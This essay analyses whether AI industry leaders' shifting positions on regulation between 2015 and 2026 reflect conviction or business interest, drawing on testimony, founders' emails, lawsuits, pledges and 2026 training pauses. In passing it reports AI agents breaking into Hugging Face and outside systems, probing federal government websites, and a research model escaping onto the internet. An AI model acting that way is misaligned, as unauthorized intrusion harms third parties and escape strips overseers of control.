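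Some of this change is smaller than it sounds. Altman said "disastrous" when the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him about heavy-handed prior approval on the European model, and few witnesses would praise a policy described that way. Supporting government licenses for companies is also compatible with opposing government approval of each product. But in 2023 Altman had suggested requirements for release as well as development, so he did reverse himself on approval before release. He also went from wanting mandatory standards to thinking them optional.

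Altman's beliefs about China are a more likely explanation for the change than new evidence about the danger. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and someone who had wanted licenses because powerful AI was coming should have wanted them more once it seemed close. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled OpenAI's best, and an executive could sincerely conclude that an approval process would give up the American lead. OpenAI's finances had also changed. Altman announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, at the White House that January, and a company spending on that scale loses more from any delay. These developments came in the same month that a president who wanted fewer rules took office.

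OpenAI's written requests changed in the same way. In March 2025, after Trump had rescinded Biden's order, Lehane suggested that the US AI Safety Institute could be the industry's main point of contact with the government (Insurance Journal, 2025), a much smaller role than that of an agency that can revoke a license. By August, OpenAI (2025) had warned Governor Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state regulations had held up California's work on transistors.

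### OpenAI's partial return in 2026

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy that compared AI's coming effects with the Industrial Revolution and proposed tax reform and a four-day workweek. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concludes that companies can float such ideas knowing they will probably go nowhere, and still claim that they warned Washington. OpenAI's paper is weak evidence of Altman's views on safety rules, since it deals with jobs and taxes. It is also weak evidence that the company would sacrifice its own interests, because a proposed tax costs it nothing until Congress enacts it.

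That June, Altman asked Congress to reject any requirement for federal sign-off before a model's release, according to people familiar with his message cited in Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). He instead asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists there with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Days earlier, Trump had signed the order on voluntary review after cutting the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Under Altman's proposal, government scientists would examine finished models but have no power to stop their release, whereas in 2023 he had asked for tests backed by that authority.

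The tone changed over the summer. On July 29 Altman told reporters in Washington that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). OpenAI was also backing state laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes this as a backup plan after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation foundered. Even so, OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in Illinois pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that has often opposed the company.

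On September 9, Lehane (2026) asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation before it adjourned. He proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting for the few laboratories at the frontier, with exemptions for start-ups and for open models behind the frontier. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had not previously endorsed, and wrote that the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

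This goes well beyond what Altman wanted in May 2025 but falls short of what he wanted in 2023. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the requests. In Lehane's post, however, the gate is a procedure that OpenAI applies to its own new model, Astra, before using it more widely inside the company. Lehane did not ask Congress for a regulator that could block a model at such a gate.

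An explanation based on beliefs needs evidence like the jump in capabilities, and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that the appeal came after some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue. Two details weaken this explanation. Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning that it lobbied against the bill before Newsom signed it. The New York Times also reported in late September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If so, the executives had some of the evidence well before the position changed, and the new factor in July was publicity. Alternatively, they may have doubted the warnings until the incidents proved them right, in which case they did learn from the evidence, but slowly and only after harm had been done.

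Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the industry must slow the development of frontier models. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Two days later he welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had requested the exemption so that companies could coordinate. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had begun writing "safety cases", documented arguments that a project is safe, before its larger training runs.

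OpenAI's postponement of its share sale may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to outlaw the most advanced AI, and members of Congress were pressing Speaker Johnson to keep the House in session. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues more harshly that business has no need to capture regulations it created itself. On both readings, OpenAI's enthusiasm should fade if the threat does. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI that month as the company most supportive of bipartisan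 talks in the Senate, so its conduct in those talks when no election is near should help test this prediction.

### Elon Musk, before and after xAI

Musk's warnings have changed little since 2014. At a meeting of US governors in July 2017, he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and said it was a rare case where governments should regulate before a disaster. Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, who had cut regulations in office, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the first task was to learn as much as possible. At the time, he co-chaired OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, and ran Tesla, whose driver-assistance software might have been covered by any broad AI rule. He had no obvious material gain from asking for regulation, and belief explains the request better than interest does.

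Musk's motives are harder to infer from 2023 on. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023. Less than two weeks later, he was among the best-known signers of the open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI had no model yet, so a pause would have held OpenAI back while he hired engineers and bought chips. xAI's first model, Grok, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have applied to it. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were not building competing companies, also signed the letter, but that doesn't show why Musk did.

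Once xAI was training large models, the two motives began to diverge, and Musk's support for SB 1047 in August 2024 is the best evidence that his fear is real. xAI has been less welcoming to other rules. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In April 2026 it sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, arguing in both cases that the state was violating its freedom of speech.

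These lawsuits are consistent with what Musk told the governors, because neither law concerns catastrophe. Someone can fear that machines will escape human control and still object to telling competitors what data a model learned from. But the lawsuits do show that he supports early regulation in fewer cases than his 2017 speech implied. xAI did agree in May 2026, along with Google and Microsoft, to let the Commerce Department evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). That arrangement was voluntary, and the administration supported it.

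On September 12 Musk quoted Amodei's essay and wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz treats this as a shock because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That overlooks the 2023 letter, in which Musk called for a pause when he had no models of his own. He did stop calling for one in the following years, while xAI was building models and trying to catch up. He may have feared AI throughout, with his business interests determining when he acted on that fear.

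### Marc Andreessen's change of party

Andreessen supported Democratic presidential candidates for most of his career, including Hillary Clinton in 2016. On July 16, 2024, he and Ben Horowitz announced on their podcast that they were backing Trump. They gave several reasons, each involving both a belief and a material interest.

They also objected to President Biden's proposal for a 25 percent minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million, which would have counted gains on assets the households had not sold. Andreessen, who would have been subject to the tax himself, said it would make start-ups implausible, since founders could owe tax on shares that nobody would yet buy. The argument is reasonable, and most founders in the 2017 survey, who accepted higher taxes on large incomes, might have agreed with it.

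On cryptocurrency, he accused the administration of trying to destroy a young industry through enforcement instead of writing clear rules. Andreessen Horowitz had raised more than $7 billion for crypto funds, and federal regulators were suing companies it had invested in, including the exchange Coinbase.

Andreessen's reason related to AI was a set of meetings with Biden officials in the spring of 2024. He gave his fullest account that December, after the election, in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. He said the officials had told him that two or three large companies working closely with the government would control AI, and that there was no point in funding AI start-ups. The published policy was much milder, since Biden's order on safety tests did not restrict investment. Andreessen may have heard a careless remark or mistaken a prediction for a plan. If he believed what he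 says he heard, it would be almost impossible to separate his principles from his financial interest, because a ban on competing with the largest laboratories would have violated his idea of a free economy and ruined a good part of his business.

Andreessen changed parties but not his position on AI rules. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he borrowed Yandle's terms, calling safety advocates the Baptists and chief executives who wanted licenses the bootleggers. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas hostile to progress. In December 2023, Horowitz announced that the firm would support any candidate who favored new technology, regardless of party. All of this came before the meetings, so they can at most have decided whom he voted for.

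Andreessen kept supporting Trump after the 2025 tariffs, which expanded the government's role in business and raised costs for many young companies. A general belief in free markets therefore cannot fully explain his support, though someone with that belief might care more about AI and crypto than about trade. Reid Hoffman, another venture investor with large stakes in AI, backed Kamala Harris in 2024, so financial interests did not determine which candidate an investor supported. They were a better predictor of positions on SB 1047, which venture investors opposed almost unanimously, whichever party they supported.

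### Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei

LeCun is the clearest case of a leader whose position did not change. In 2023 he called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". In November 2025, when Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to an Anthropic report about a cyberattack, LeCun told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun had held the same views as an academic and at Meta, which he left around the end of that year to start his own company. His consistency is weaker evidence of conviction because his new company also favors open research, so rules that burden open models would hurt him in either job.

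Amodei's worry about AI is just as constant, but his policy position has changed twice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he describes a single change. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules. Then its model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and he decided it was time for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

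That account leaves out Amodei's own testimony of July 2023. He told the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May that new models, like cars and airplanes, should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. By July 2024 Anthropic was asking California to drop most enforcement that would take place before harm occurred. Amodei went from supporting testing before release to supporting transparency, and then back to testing, much as OpenAI moved away from supporting regulation and then part of the way back.

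Anthropic softened its position while Biden was still president, so Trump's victory cannot explain the change. The company may have concluded, as Amodei says, that the tests were not yet good enough to write into law. It may also have softened because California was about to pass a bill with penalties in 2024, whereas its general request to senators in 2023 had carried no consequences for the company. Both probably played a part, and Amodei's silence about the earlier testimony is some reason to doubt that his explanation is complete.

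Anthropic has softened its own commitments as well. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. A company can consistently support a law that binds everyone while refusing to bind only itself, but a company in a race would also refuse for financial reasons. Amodei similarly wrote in his essay on slowing down that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

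His company has also warned investors, whom a salesman would not want to frighten. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology. Lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so this is weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than it seems, but it does match what the company had told senators.

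### What the 2024 election changed

The 2024 election is a simpler explanation for the difference between executives' statements in 2023 and 2025 than their beliefs or business interests. On this account, they told a Democratic administration that they welcomed oversight and a Republican one that they needed freedom because that was what each wanted to hear. If so, neither set of statements reveals much about what the executives thought.

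The May 2025 hearing supports this view. Cruz opened it by attacking European rules and Biden's order. Altman then set aside his prepared remarks, saying that Cruz had inspired him, and told a story about growing up with a computer in an attic in St. Louis. He added, "I don't want to live in Europe either." Altman had also written in 2016 that watching Trump was chilling for anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s, but in January 2025 he wrote that watching him more carefully had changed his perspective.

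Other executives changed their positions at the same time. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had endorsed licenses for highly capable models in 2023. In May 2025 he sat on the same panel as Altman, and Lima-Strong reports that all four executives on it urged a hands-off approach. When leaders of separate companies change in the same direction within two years, a shared cause is more likely than each leader changing their mind separately. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so Smith's and Altman's changes were not independent, and competition from China was also a shared cause.

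The election does not explain some positions well. Before it, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic negotiated changes that weakened the bill. Andreessen was hostile to AI rules even earlier. In March 2025, just after the new administration ordered the removal of barriers to AI, Anthropic asked it to build up the government's capacity to test models for national security risks. The election seems to have changed how readily executives called for regulation. Before it, OpenAI could oppose a state bill by saying that regulation should be federal. Afterward, the federal government was not going to regulate, and Altman no longer asked it to.

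OpenAI asked for binding rules in September 2026, while Trump was still resisting them, which suggests that the president's views were not decisive. Voters' views had changed faster than the White House's. By October members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at its harms, according to figures cited by POGO. Lehane, who plans OpenAI's political strategy, had told Axios that politicians "will move very quickly if they see voter sentiment". He was talking about politicians, but this belief would give him good reason to watch voters too.

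The most useful statements for judging motives are those an executive made against the mood of the audience. Musk's appeal to a governor who disliked regulation is one example, and Anthropic's request of March 2025 is a less clear one. Andreessen's essay of June 2023 is another, since much of the industry was asking for rules at the time. Altman's 2015 essay also counts, because few people were then thinking about regulating AI, but his testimony in 2023 and 2025 suited the committees that heard it.

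### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, technology leaders who had disagreed about AI for a decade signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Altman, who was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, did not sign. The accord's name comes from Trump's preferred term for AI, which he told federal agencies to adopt in a separate executive order the same day, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

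The text fills about a page, with the signatures on another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also keep their models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
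- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties, and its reported terms include no penalties for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The signers acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

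The accord requires so little that signing it does not show much about the signers' motives. Someone who believes in catastrophic risk would sign it as a beginning, and a company hoping to avoid a law would sign it as a substitute for one. The reactions Basu reports divide the same way. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Two weeks earlier, Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Agreeing to install controls and audits does not meet that challenge, because a company can comply with every layer and still train its next model as fast as before.

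Meta signed Trump's voluntary commitment after refusing in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice, which was also voluntary but was backed by a law that regulators could enforce with fines. Zuckerberg, who in 2016 thought the fear of an AI takeover hysterical, could sign Trump's version without changing his mind about either the danger or the regulators. OpenAI's signature is the hardest to reconcile with its recent statements, because Brockman signed twenty days after Lehane wrote, on September 9, that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

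## Private records and choices that cost money

Signing the White House accord cost its signers nothing, and they did it in public. An email to one colleague is better evidence of motive because its writer had no voters or regulators to please, and a choice that loses money is also better evidence.

Both private records and choices that cost money can mislead. Private emails mostly reach the public through lawsuits, in which each side releases the passages that help its case. The emails may also have been written to persuade, since a founder who writes to a rich friend may want a donation. A choice that costs a leader money may bring enough publicity or recruits to make up for the loss. Observers also have to judge the cost by what the leader could have expected at the time, because some sacrifices later make people rich.

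### The founders' emails

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case and OpenAI's blog posts about it made public dozens of emails the founders exchanged between 2015 and 2018.

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that in that case it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI at Y Combinator. A nonprofit would own the technology, the staff could earn as much as at a successful start-up, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

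Altman's private messages to Musk expressed the same view of AI as the essays he had published that February and March, which is evidence that his warnings were sincere. But Musk already feared AI and could pay for a laboratory. A month later, Altman suggested holding back an open letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. Altman may have thought that people would listen more closely to someone who was building AI. The delay also meant that he would be calling for regulation as the founder of a laboratory subject to it.

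Caution and advantage are hard to separate in other emails too. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, partly because someone unscrupulous could use what it published. He added that sharing everything was good for recruitment for now. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI's public commitment to openness was therefore partly a hiring tool. Also in 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he expected disaster if it won the race. He had nothing to sell to the colleagues who read this, so it is good evidence that he was afraid.

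By 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would be in charge. They agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk wanted to control it. OpenAI (2025) states in a court filing that the others refused. Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk in an email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Sutskever and Brockman worked closely with both Musk and Altman but could not tell how far ambition drove them.

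Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote in an email that the project "needs billions per year immediately" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI published the email and uses it to argue that Musk knew donations would never be enough.

Brockman's private journal is the only one of these records that had no intended reader. In 2017, while weighing Musk's terms, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers obtained the journal and quoted it in court. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses them of cherry-picking and gives an example from Musk's remarks that year. The lawyers had quoted Musk as wanting OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic" but left out what he said about turning it into a B-corp or a C-corp, both for-profit forms. OpenAI in turn chose which passages to restore. The journal entry shows that Brockman thought about getting rich, but he could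 also have feared AI.

### The trial and a leaked memo

Musk had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI and gave about $38 million. At the trial in the spring of 2026 he asked the judge to undo the for-profit conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and award any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Fortune (2026). Seeking no money for himself suggests a principled motive, but he owned xAI, a competitor, and could have gained a great deal if he had won. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and a forced return to nonprofit status would have put both in doubt.

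After three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)), so the court made no finding on whether the founders had meant their promises. The lawyers were also looking for documents about a charitable promise, so the released emails contain little about lobbying.

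Companies' private statements about policy seldom become public. Two exceptions are OpenAI's white paper for European officials and a message Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff in July 2025. He told them that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators and he was "not thrilled" about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Amodei had argued in public that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. The message is evidence that he also held that belief in private, but compromised on it when Anthropic needed capital.

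### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, under the nonprofit's control, and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything beyond that. The limit was unlikely to cost investors anything, because hardly any start-up returns that much.

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run a laboratory without staff. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

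In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh public goals against profit, and kept the right to appoint the company's board. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. If the 2026 funding round diluted every shareholder equally, the nonprofit's stake was worth about $190 billion that March, making it one of the richest charities in the world. But it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, which would have been worth more than its stake if OpenAI grows as its leaders predict. The public, whom the nonprofit exists to serve, bore that loss. A purely profit-seeking company would have made the same change, and would probably have removed the nonprofit altogether if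 state officials had let it.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 after disagreements over its direction, and founded Anthropic. They gave up future shares in a leading laboratory for a start-up with no product. This is only modest evidence of conviction, because ambitious employees often leave to start companies, and the founders are now far richer than they would have been as OpenAI staff.

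Anthropic's next choice is harder to explain by profit. It had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. Amodei has said the company wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the consumer market. Anthropic was tiny and might have struggled to serve millions of users, and its leaders talked about the delay only after it had come to reflect well on them. Even so, few start-ups short of money would have held back their only product.

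Anthropic also gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, the right to elect a majority of its board. The arrangement could cost investors money if the trustees block a profitable decision, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. The trust has not yet publicly overruled the company. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which will be a large sacrifice if they do it.

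### Google's weapons pledge

Google decided to leave Project Maven in 2018 after months of protest, in which about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and around a dozen resigned. In a leaked email from the previous autumn, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when they announced the contract, because weaponized AI was such a sensitive subject. She was thinking about publicity, at least in that message.

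In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Even if Google had been certain to win, the contract would have brought in an average of at most $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its parent company's 2018 revenue of $137 billion. Losing its best AI engineers could easily have cost more, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same pledge.

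Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. He may have changed his mind about the world, as he said, but the military market had also grown, and Google's staff had less power to object after large layoffs. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each.

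### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost its contract within eight months. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it did not give way. Amodei refused, and Hegseth made the designation in February 2026. The Pentagon could then remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

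The contract was worth little more than two days of Anthropic's sales. The designation was the larger threat, because defense contractors include some of the country's biggest software buyers. Anthropic's executives told a court that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. A plaintiff has reason to give a high estimate, but even a tenth of that amount would exceed the value of the contract. Anthropic's shareholders bore the cost, and military users had to switch to other models.

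The company won one of its two lawsuits. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, which was based on a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic is considering a further appeal.

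Anthropic did benefit from its refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and giving in would have angered many of the company's own engineers. Anthropic was also defending its right to decide how customers use its product, and control is a material interest too. But it could not have counted on the publicity, whereas Hegseth had announced the punishment in advance. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break, and said that the agreement limited the same two uses. If those limits are as firm as the ones Anthropic wanted, Anthropic took a heavy loss over a difference in wording. If they are weaker, OpenAI accepted terms that its rival would not. Either way, the refusal is the strongest evidence that belief affects what Anthropic does.

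This is evidence about only a narrow belief, however. Anthropic had willingly sold Claude to the military and objected to only two uses. Someone could object to those uses and still want no safety regulation.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the late summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause, which came after two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and began monitoring far more of its training. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the training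 it monitors. OpenAI has said it will not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so its investors are left to pay it.

OpenAI had already promised much of this in its *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy of April 2025, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk. Some outside experts thought the company had acted late. In July Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the Hugging Face break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, and had released the model by September 11. The August pause therefore did little to delay its main product.

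The September pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It followed a research model's escape onto the internet. The public learned of the pause only on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* therefore presents the pause as following the disclosure. If OpenAI's later dates are right, the pause began five days before the bad press, which makes it look more like a response to danger than to embarrassment. However, OpenAI had already known for some time what it would have to disclose.

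Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If rival laboratories are about three months apart, the two pauses, which lasted 25 days in all, used up about a quarter of such a lead by a rough estimate. The actual loss was probably smaller, since some work continued and OpenAI went on selling its existing models.

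Money could also have favored a slower pace. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Slowing training can free computers to serve paying customers, if the company is able to reassign them. Altman himself gave a commercial reason, saying that the shift toward safety had a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in how American companies develop AI (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). After two escapes, a profit-seeking company afraid of lawsuits and new laws might well have paused for a few weeks too.

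Anthropic did not pause in August, saying that its safeguards already prevented the behavior that had forced OpenAI to stop (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

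Anthropic's delay is better evidence of belief than OpenAI's pauses, because no incident forced it and the company had filed to sell shares the month before. Investors usually dislike late products. But outsiders cannot check whether the model would have been late anyway, and better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking Congress for a speed limit on the whole industry, which would slow his rivals too. He also committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, although he had earlier called for 60 (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The 46-day gap is a fair measure of how much further he would go if every company had to do the same.

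### Commitments kept and dropped

Counting a company's costly choices but not the promises it abandoned can make the company look better than it should. The table lists ten prominent commitments by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and what each company stood to lose by keeping them.

| Commitment | Price of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Part of a growing defense market | Dropped, February 2025 |
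| OpenAI: no military use of its models | Defense contracts | Dropped, January 2024 |
| OpenAI: profits above a cap go to the nonprofit (2019) | Money from new investors | Dropped, October 2025 |
| OpenAI: a fifth of the computing power it had secured for research on controlling superintelligence (2023) | Computing power for products | Never delivered, according to former staff; team dissolved, May 2024 |
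| OpenAI: no release of high-risk models without set safeguards (2023) | Sales lost to a less careful rival | Loosened, April 2025 |
| Anthropic: no training of more capable models without adequate safeguards (2023) | Falling behind in the race | Dropped, February 2026 |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon contract and contractors' business | Kept, February 2026 |
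| OpenAI: safeguards during development of Critical models | Weeks of training, and monitoring | Kept in August 2026, after an incident |
| OpenAI: the nonprofit appoints the board | Investors' control | Kept, after talks with state officials |
| Anthropic: an independent trust can elect most of the board | Investors' control | Kept, but untested |

The companies dropped or loosened six of the ten promises. Of the four they kept, only Anthropic's limits on military use held when the company knew it faced a heavy penalty. OpenAI accounts for four of the six failures. Anthropic gave up its central safety promise in the same month that it defied the Pentagon. The list probably exaggerates the rate of failure, because broken promises get more news coverage than kept ones.

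The companies gave similar reasons. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it said it would remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic also pointed to its competitors, and Google to a global contest for leadership. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments and companies use the race with China in this way to justify abandoning oversight, and that the argument persists because it serves powerful interests. He adds that any lead is short-lived, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. This would not persuade a leader who sincerely believes that a few months' lead will decide who controls AI, but that belief also suits a company that wants to keep selling.

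Safety policies also leave the final decision to people with a stake in the outcome. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of experts recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may reject its advice. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

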